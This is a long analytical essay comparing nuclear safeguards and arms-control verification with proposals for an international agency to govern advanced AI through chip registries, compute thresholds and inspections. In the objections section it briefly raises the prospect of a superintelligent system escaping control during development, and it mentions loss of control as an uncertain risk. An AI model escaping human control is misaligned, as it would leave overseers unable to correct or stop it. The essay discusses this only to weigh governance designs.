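NPT members without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities to the IAEA. Inspectors use this information to divide each facility into "material balance areas", zones where they can measure all the material that enters, leaves or stays.

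The facility's operator keeps accounts of the nuclear material in each area and periodically takes a physical inventory. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports. They also count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container, although the seal can't prevent it. If the seal on a reactor core is intact, inspectors need not measure the fuel inside until the operator next opens the core, which may be 18 months later.

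The accounts then yield a figure called material unaccounted for (MUF), which the IAEA defines in its 2022 safeguards glossary as the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory:

MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

Suppose a plant starts the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. Its books should show 105 kg. If the operator measures 103 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

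To judge whether that matters, inspectors compare the missing amount with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The missing 2 kg is therefore a quarter of a significant quantity. The same shortfall in four consecutive periods would add up to a significant quantity, so inspectors also track the cumulative total.

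The apparent loss may be measurement error. At a plant that handles separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure is a problem. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, some discrepancy is normal because no measurement is exact. The IAEA expects an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of about 0.5% at a plant that makes plutonium fuel and 1% at one that separates plutonium from used fuel. On 105 kg, these are roughly 0.5 kg and 1 kg. A 2 kg gap would therefore be about four standard deviations at the fuel plant, far too large to attribute to measurement error. At the separation plant it would be about two, which is suspicious but could happen by chance.

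This problem is much worse at large plants. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Annual accounts cannot show whether such a plant has lost enough for a bomb, so inspectors also need cameras, seals and more frequent balances.

Time matters as well as quantity. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, and plutonium in used reactor fuel in one to three months. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. An older IAEA glossary, from 2001, gives the matching "timeliness goals" for detecting a diversion:

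- one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor;
- three months for the same materials in used fuel;
- one year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

These goals apply unless the agency has concluded that a country has no hidden nuclear activities. They are not especially strict, since a state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection might have its weapon components ready before the inspectors returned. Sampling also leaves gaps. In 2001 the IAEA designed its accounting checks to detect a diversion with a probability of either 90% or 20%, depending on the level of assurance it wanted. The agency says it cannot provide absolute assurance, and it relies partly on the risk of discovery to deter cheating.

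Counting AI chips would in one respect be easier than weighing plutonium, because chips are discrete items and a missing one could not be mistaken for measurement error. But a material balance cannot show what a chip is computing.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but their coverage varied. In India, Israel and Pakistan they covered only specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In the five recognised nuclear powers they covered civilian facilities that the IAEA selected from lists those governments had volunteered. IAEA inspectors have therefore never policed the competition between the leading nuclear states, so an "IAEA for AI" meant to restrain the United States and China would need a role that the IAEA does not have.

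### Chernobyl and Iraq

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, an IAEA conference adopted the convention on notification and a second convention on how states can request and provide help. The notification convention entered into force in October and the assistance convention the following February.

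The IAEA already had voluntary guidelines on both subjects from 1984 and 1985, so its experts had texts to work from. The conventions also demanded little of governments, which had to share information about an accident but could run their reactors as before. A convention on the safety of nuclear power stations came only in 1994, and it relies on national reports and criticism from other members, without inspectors. States thus accepted a duty to warn one another years before they accepted duties to prevent accidents, which is a useful precedent for designing a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents.

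Iraq exposed a flaw in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors could check whether a country's declaration was correct, but had little means of checking whether it was complete. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared and found the accounts broadly in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at a site their colleagues had visited routinely.

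The IAEA took six years to repair its inspection system. In 1992 its board required states to submit the design of a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1993 the agency began a review, Programme 93+2, which separated proposals it could carry out under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. Member states approved the proposals needing new authority in 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol, under which a country reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places. In 1999 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in a country was in peaceful use.

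This sequencing was sensible because the agency did not delay the easy improvements while it negotiated the hard ones. But the Additional Protocol is voluntary for each state, and governments with something to hide have the least reason to accept it.

### How Washington and Moscow checked each other

The United States and the Soviet Union verified limits on their own weapons separately from the IAEA. They began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 and signed the first agreements in May 1972, one of which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each country checked the other with "national technical means", mainly satellites. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide anything the agreement covered, and set up a commission where officials could raise suspicions in private.

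Satellite monitoring came before on-site inspection because satellites could observe a country without its permission. The Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as spies, but American satellites had been photographing its territory since 1960. The negotiators then chose limits that satellites could check. Satellites could monitor missile silos, which are large, fixed and slow to build, but not warheads, which are small enough to hide in a shed, so the first SALT agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries responded by fitting several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing within the agreed number of launchers.

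*Cold War to Code War* (2024), an essay by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, credits SALT with building "a foundation of trust between the superpowers". It suggests that shared technical standards, shared code repositories and outside audits might do the same for AI. The analogy is rather loose, because a shared code repository works only if both sides put the right code in it, whereas satellites were attractive for monitoring SALT because they didn't require trust.

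On-site inspection came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Many of these missiles were mobile, so satellites could not reliably count them. Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader from 1985, was willing to admit foreign inspectors. They confirmed the initial numbers, watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles and made visits at short notice. They could also monitor the gates of one missile factory in each country for up to 13 years. The Soviet factory still produced a permitted missile, part of which closely resembled a banned one, so inspectors had to check what left the factory.

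The United States still withdrew from the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. That left New START, which had entered into force in February 2011. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026), it capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total.

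New START broke down gradually, starting with verification. The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though it promised to respect the caps. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Washington found this harder to confirm without inspectors on Russian bases.

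In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the caps for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. Trump called for a new treaty the same day, Sasipornkarn (2026) reports in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*. The following week Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026). The treaty's expiry removed the last legal caps on the two largest arsenals, and only an informal understanding that either government could drop at any time might replace them.

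American officials want the next agreement to include China, whose arsenal is smaller but growing. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient", and notes that a similar dialogue among five nuclear powers has run since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. A day after the meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called it a possible starting point but saw no grounds for expecting formal talks soon, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

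### When states refuse to comply

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let safeguards begin until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, the government refused and threatened to leave the treaty. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal put off a full inspection of its past activities until much of the reactor project was complete, but the project never got that far. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

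The inspectors detected the discrepancy within months, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. But no government found a response that it was willing to carry out and that would change North Korea's mind.

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) uses three other cases to show how little an inspectorate can enforce. The IAEA can investigate and report, but it cannot punish. After Iran's secret nuclear work came to light in the early 2000s, the agency found Iran in violation and referred it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Iran then agreed in negotiations to limit its programme and accept extensive inspection in return for sanctions relief. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States abandoned it in 2018 after a change of president.

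Wasil's other two cases concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has verified the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. It can in principle send a "challenge inspection" to any member at 12 hours' notice, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up the stockpile it declared. Chemical attacks continued, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia, Syria's ally, used its position on the Security Council to block stronger measures.

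In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Wasil writes that the OPCW opened no official investigation and that Russia "lost its seat on the OPCW". Russia remained a member, but it had lost its seat on the executive council in an election in November 2023, months before the American finding. These details slightly weaken the example as a case of punishment, but they support the broader point that international bodies find it very hard to act against a great power.

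By July 2023, OPCW inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, including those of the United States and Russia. Wasil's cases leave out this success. Verification worked well for governments that had decided to disarm and wanted others to know it.

Wasil concludes that compliance will rise and fall with political relations, and that an AI agreement should aim to buy time for safety research and not be expected to last forever. In 2024 Wasil noted that the Iran deal had not fully dissolved. But in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and in August Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions, which came back into force in late September. Further strikes hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog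 urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and inspectors lost most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran had not let them back into the bombed facilities by November 2026, and that its highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, this would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

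The IAEA also cannot account for a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Whoever is more to blame, a government that expects its enemies to bomb the sites it declares has a strong motive to declare fewer of them.

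### How much the crises caused

| Shock | What followed | Delay | Earlier groundwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | IAEA, July 1957 | Almost 12 years | Wartime proposals for international control |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months | Discussions since 1954 and drafts in early 1962 |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 months | Negotiations since 1958 |
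| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | NPT, July 1968 | 5 years and 8 months | Irish proposal of 1958 |
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, 1978 | Just under 4 years | Zangger's committee, from 1971 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Voluntary IAEA guidelines of 1984 and 1985 |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Model Additional Protocol, May 1997 | 6 years | Comprehensive safeguards since the early 1970s |

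Hiroshima is a weak explanation for the founding of the IAEA, which came twelve years later, after governments had tried and failed to establish international control and had run an arms race. The agency owed at least as much to the Soviet bomb, the market for reactors and Eisenhower's wish to present nuclear technology in a better light. Röhrlich calls it too simple to think that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they could not prevent that spread.

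The case for Chernobyl is much stronger. Before the accident, governments had been content with voluntary guidelines, and they agreed to binding rules within five months of it. The hotline is similar, since the idea had made no progress for eight years and became an agreement within eight months of the crisis. In both cases officials already had a draft, and the measure was cheap and did not limit anyone's weapons. The longer delays were mostly for agreements that required states to admit inspectors, forgo weapons or give up sales.

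This table overstates how often crises lead to institutions, because it includes only crises that an institution followed. ControlAI lists two other close calls: a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed Soviet leaders, and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 that Russian officials briefly mistook for a nuclear attack. The exercise produced no new institution of its own. Partly because of the rocket incident, the United States and Russia planned a joint centre for sharing warnings of missile launches. They signed an agreement in 2000 to build it in Moscow, but it never opened.

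Crises can also destroy what earlier diplomacy built. The immediate result of the attacks on Iran in 2025 was less inspection. After an AI disaster, governments might bomb data centres instead of cooperating, and the owners of the remaining data centres might then stop telling inspectors where they are.

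## 2023 onwards: proposals for an IAEA for AI

According to Röhrlich, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the United States Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a successful precedent for regulating technology. Later that month, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two other OpenAI co-founders, argued that superintelligence will probably need "something like an IAEA". An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt parts of this voluntarily, then individual countries would require it, and the agency would come last.

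UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea in June. Fortune (2023) reported that he would welcome a new AI agency and had suggested the IAEA as a model because it is based on knowledge and has some regulatory powers. In July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he also named as models the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*).

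OpenAI and Guterres proposed rather different agencies. OpenAI wanted one that would set standards and carry out inspections, as the IAEA does, but not promote the technology. It also wanted the agency to have the power to restrict deployment, which the IAEA lacks, since nuclear inspectors can report a violation but cannot close a plant. Guterres wanted an agency that would promote AI as much as protect against its risks. It would help countries benefit from AI and run whatever monitoring governments agreed on. Neither explained how anyone would enforce the rules against a government that refused them.

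OpenAI proposed controlled development while safety was still an unsolved problem, an order that suited a company that intended to keep building. Altman and his co-founders thought that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, because the cost of building it was falling and more groups were trying. Stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. They suggested that governments might instead merge the leading projects, or cap the yearly growth of AI capability, while researchers worked out how to make superintelligence safe.

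Guterres noted that only member states could create such an agency, according to Seed Daily. They have not done so. In 2025 the General Assembly instead set the terms for a scientific panel on AI, which is much closer to the IPCC than to the IAEA, and for a regular dialogue on AI governance. The panel and the dialogue both appear in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

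### Five designs

The calls of mid-2023 came without a substantive plan, as Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out. Researchers soon supplied several. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and various universities, divided the work among four possible institutions:

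- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on benefits and risks, as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its models include the IAEA and ICAO.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it. One of its models is the Atomic Development Authority of 1946.
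- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and models they need for safety research, on the pattern of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposals. The IPCC's latest assessment drew on 14,000 papers, and a commission on AI would have had far less to assess in 2023. A Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the systems. The Collaborative would face the same difficulty as Atoms for Peace, because a general-purpose system that helps a poor country's chemists could also help somebody make a weapon. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might have to join a governance regime before they receive the technology, which would reverse the order the United States chose in 1953.

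Under the least intrusive form of monitoring, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter organisation would check whether each country's laws and regulators meet the standard, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does with its rules against money laundering. Under the most intrusive form, inspectors would find and visit large data centres, roughly as the IAEA visits nuclear plants. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

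In 2023, Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, published a separate proposal with other colleagues that takes the middle course. Belfield explains that their International AI Organisation would certify countries rather than companies. Countries could then refuse AI products from an uncertified country, much as Ho and colleagues say states bar flights from places without ICAO certification. Companies would have to open their data centres only to their own government's inspectors, which would protect their secrets. But the organisation would depend on governments to be honest about their national champions.

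Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would eventually inspect firms and data centres itself, and sets out five stages for getting there. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models, would first run their own evaluations and then share their methods, which governments would turn into common standards at international AI summits. The agency would then check whether companies had kept their published promises, and finally try out inspections. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology as well as control it.

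A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency as the NPT supports the IAEA. NPT members may export nuclear material only under safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. They would first record each chip in a registry, which could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. According to Belfield, only about one chip in 400,000 would be advanced enough to matter.

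Auditors would then check a random sample of chips. If a company had diverted 1% of its chips, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. With later chips, auditors could also check location by sending a chip a cryptographic challenge and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away. A more distant chip could pass this test only if somebody had stolen its secret key and answered from a nearer place.

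Hatz describes two further designs from 2024. Chips for Peace, by Cullen O'Keefe, adapts the name and idea of Atoms for Peace. Its members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that did not join. The "NPT+" proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues would limit the spread of the most advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits. It would rely less on intrusive monitoring, which might make it easier to negotiate but perhaps also easier to break.

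| Design | Who is inspected | What is counted | What a refusing state loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | National regulators, and possibly data centres | Compliance with safety standards, and possibly large training runs | Access to shared AI systems or compute, and markets for its own AI |
| International AI Organisation | National regulators | Whether a country's rules and their enforcement meet the standard | Its certificate, and markets for its AI products |
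| International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement | Firms and data centres | Training runs above about 10^26 operations, and advanced chips | New advanced chips |
| Chips for Peace | Frontier developers, by their own governments | Frontier projects and the inputs they need | Chips and other essential inputs |
| NPT+ | Holders of advanced AI, with lighter checks | The spread of advanced AI and its hardware | Probably its share of the benefits |

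All five designs allow AI development to continue. A later draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, would instead create an agency to enforce a halt.

Withholding chips is the strongest of these penalties because chips go out of date. A state can store uranium for decades, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new generations of chips, so its suppliers keep their leverage. The penalty would work best on importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It would not work on the United States, which would be doing the withholding, and it would weaken as China made better chips of its own.

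Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, and that existing export controls could give countries a reason to join it. Such an agency would do little about the race between the United States and China. The export controls could themselves keep China out. The World Internet Conference report, led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, praises the IAEA for combining rigorous inspection with technical help, but criticises export controls as a zero-sum policy that leaves less room for cooperation. If the Chinese government agrees, it might accept an agency like the IAEA but reject the chips agreement meant to support it.

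According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means. If they are right, some strategic stability has to come before nonproliferation can include both rivals. A club of allies could start sooner because it would not need the rival's consent, but it would lack a strength of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included the Soviet Union from the start.

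### Chips and fissile material

Most of these designs rely on a comparison between AI chips and fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. A state building a uranium bomb has to obtain uranium and enrich it in a plant, much as a company training a frontier model has to obtain chips and run them in a data centre for months. Both processes need a scarce input and a large industrial site, so inspectors can monitor the input and the site without waiting for the finished product.

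By one measure, the AI supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips have one to three. The chip companies are also all in the United States or a handful of its allies.

The comparison between chips and uranium is a little loose, because a training run does not use up its chips. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so an inspector needs to know how long they ran as well as how many there are. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time would take about 2.9 million days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer could reach the same total with 29,000 chips in 100 days, or with 10,000 chips in more than nine months. An agency could use a registry to identify who was able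 to cross the threshold, but not who had crossed it.

Belfield describes one way to narrow this gap. An auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

Hidden fissile material is also easier to find than hidden chips. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) note that routine inspections can detect even tiny traces of it and expose secret work. According to Hatz, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation. Buildings and power lines give away a giant data centre but would not reveal a few crates of smuggled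 chips.

Copying is a more serious problem for the analogy. Material accounting can reveal the theft of 25 kg of enriched uranium, but not the copying of a trained model, because the original stays in place. Protecting a model therefore depends on the developer's own security. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of such security. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third level, at which a developer can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal staff. Stopping the best state hackers requires a higher level.

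Compute thresholds also go out of date as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to 10^25 after two years and 10^24 after four to keep covering equally capable systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel that could revise the threshold quickly, including by lowering it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before.

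Belfield expects compute thresholds to move in the opposite direction, rising over time so that they continue to cover only a small number of frontier systems. Both proposals measure compute, but Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop anyone from training an uncontrollable system, while Belfield wants to keep the burden on industry light. A rising threshold would work if only the newest systems are dangerous, but if systems become dangerous at some fixed level of capability, it would leave more and more dangerous systems uninspected.

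### Baker's case for verification

In 2023, Mauricio Baker examined how states had verified nuclear arms control and what this implied for AI. According to Hatz, Baker concluded that the difficulties of verifying an AI agreement could fall to levels that inspectors had already managed in the nuclear case, if the agreement focused on things inspectors can check, chiefly chips, and governments prepared the technical methods and institutions before they needed them.

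Nuclear history supports both conditions reasonably well. The SALT negotiators chose limits that satellites could check, and the IAEA could correct its methods after 1991 because it already had inspectors, agreements and laboratories. But Baker's standard of comparison is modest. Nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment programme, so verification as good as theirs would still leave some risk of a secret AI project.

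Hickey (2024), also in Hatz's review, draws another lesson from the INF Treaty, that verification is easier when inspectors can tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. Inspectors had trouble doing this at the Soviet missile factory. Chip designers might be able to build in such a difference. Belfield describes chips with limited networking, which users could not link into the large cluster that frontier training needs. If manufacturers sold these for ordinary commercial work, an inspector who found a cluster of unrestricted chips would have a much clearer reason for suspicion.

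### Objections and replies

Many critics think governments do not yet agree enough about the danger. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states act together only once they accept that a threat is credible and agree on what it is. Afina and Lewis add that the world had seen the destructive power of nuclear weapons in 1945, whereas there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. That was a fair judgement in June 2023. The evidence has grown since, although recent assessments still treat loss of control as uncertain.

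Belfield replies that key states already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will produce the missing evidence. Tests can show whether a model helps people make weapons or break into computers. They are less likely to settle the argument that matters most for superintelligence, which is about systems that nobody has built. Stewart's condition may also be too strict. Governments joined the IAEA partly because they wanted reactors, so the interest they needed to share was not necessarily a fear.

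Another objection is that AI is software. Afina and Lewis conclude that its intangible nature makes it "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", so the IAEA's methods would fail. Belfield answers that only the finished model is intangible. If compute continues to grow as it has, a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. This reply is convincing for training but does not apply once a developer has released a model for anyone to download.

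Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn take the objection further in AI Frontiers. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the material elsewhere. Smugglers already take advanced chips to China, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that if freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the newest chips will not prevent most of the uses that worry governments.

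Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that one smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the American authorities broke it up. At perhaps $30,000 each, that would be a little over 5,000 chips, which is a serious leak but far fewer than a frontier cluster contains. Downloadable models are harder to contain. Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, hosted more than two million by 2025, and people can run the smaller ones on ordinary computers.

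Gomes draws a different conclusion from facts much like those in the AI Frontiers essay. Restrictions alone push users towards smugglers, foreign providers and private copies, where auditors see less. Gomes would build safeguards into the chips that run models and let the models themselves circulate, under an international body similar in function to the IAEA. This would take years because so many existing chips lack these safeguards.

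Private companies lead the development of AI, which Guterres said has few parallels in other strategic technologies. An international agency could still oversee them through governments. IAEA safeguards agreements bind governments, which then require nuclear plant operators to keep accounts and admit inspectors. Belfield adds that a regulator could focus on five to ten very large companies, and that these companies would rather meet one set of rules than a dozen.

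Protecting AI companies' trade secrets during inspections is a harder problem. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield would therefore limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check only whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips.

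The objection about speed is stronger. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but agreed its model inspection agreement for NPT members only in the early 1970s. If AI time horizons kept doubling at the pace that METR measured in 2026, they would double more than forty times in thirteen years. That is not a realistic forecast, but an agency that developed as slowly as the IAEA would arrive too late. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of leading states might deal with urgent risks first, though they warn that other countries may then be harder to recruit. Belfield expected in 2024 that inspectors would have time because a new generation of models would appear only every one or two years, but the pace of 2026 makes that argument less reassuring.

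Critics also cite the IAEA's record, particularly its inability to make North Korea and Iran comply. Afina and Lewis reject the agency as a model for AI, but call its safeguards "extraordinarily successful" except in Iraq. They also credited it with helping to restrain Iran "thus far", a judgement that events in 2025 and 2026 have made out of date. Like the IAEA, an AI agency would probably depend on governments to act on its findings, however good its inspectors were.

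The critics prefer other models. AI Frontiers recommends adapting bodies that already regulate medicines, aircraft and telecommunications, and warns that work on an IAEA for AI takes time away from this. Afina and Lewis favour approval procedures like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, together with an international panel like the IPCC. These models would suit most AI products. But companies normally seek approval when they want to sell a product, and a superintelligent system might escape control during development. Belfield's proposals for checks before and during training address that danger more directly.

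### What the analogy is useful for

The 43 works that Hatz reviewed cover the early years of nuclear weapons, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits. Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear analogy not only supplies templates for institutions but also gives writers a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, provides cautionary lessons from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss because governments have discussed similar ones before. The analogy can be useful in these ways even if AI does not closely resemble uranium.

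Stafford and colleagues reached a new result by combining features of an arms race with those of a patent race, in which being first brings a large reward. In their model, investing in safety can increase overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. This complicates plans that start with safety research and address the race later.

Hatz's finding is persuasive as an account of how scholars use the analogy, but it cannot show that nuclear history is a better guide than aviation or medicine, because the review includes only works that draw lessons from nuclear history. If a mismatch between the two technologies also counts as a lesson, it is hard to see how the analogy could fail. Someone designing an agency would do better to ask which particular nuclear methods would work.

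Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, and considered how difficult each equivalent would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how long it would take. Roughly once a year, the agency compares what the state reports with what inspectors collect and what it learns from other sources. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with trade records, satellite images and scientific papers as well as with the inspectors' measurements.

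Three examples received ratings of high, medium and low feasibility.

The easiest proposal to implement is a public database modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System. The IAEA's software searches the web for news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity, and updates the collection twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility for analysts to confirm or discard. Independent researchers could build a similar database of AI models, chip shipments and data centres without government permission.

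Voluntary reporting received a medium rating. Some states give the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as data on trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks, and could add reports of incidents and outside audits. Krawec thinks they might do so partly to prevent stricter laws.

Full inventories of the hardware in each data centre received a low rating. They would work like the itemised lists of nuclear material that operators submit to the IAEA, but they would require a central body with the power to demand them, and none exists.

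These ratings measure how soon people could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database would reveal the least about a secret project. Hardware inventories would help most with matching chips to their owners, but they are the furthest off. The database is easy to introduce and could still usefully come first, as satellites came before inspectors in arms control. An agency that later received inventories could check them against the database.

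### The bank rules after 2008

Bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis offers another model. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, governments spent huge sums to keep other banks open. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate their regulators. In 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors dating from 1974, agreed on stricter rules known as Basel III. Most of this work repaired an existing regime, which is one reason it took only two years, whereas the IAEA was founded twelve years after atomic bombs were first used in war.

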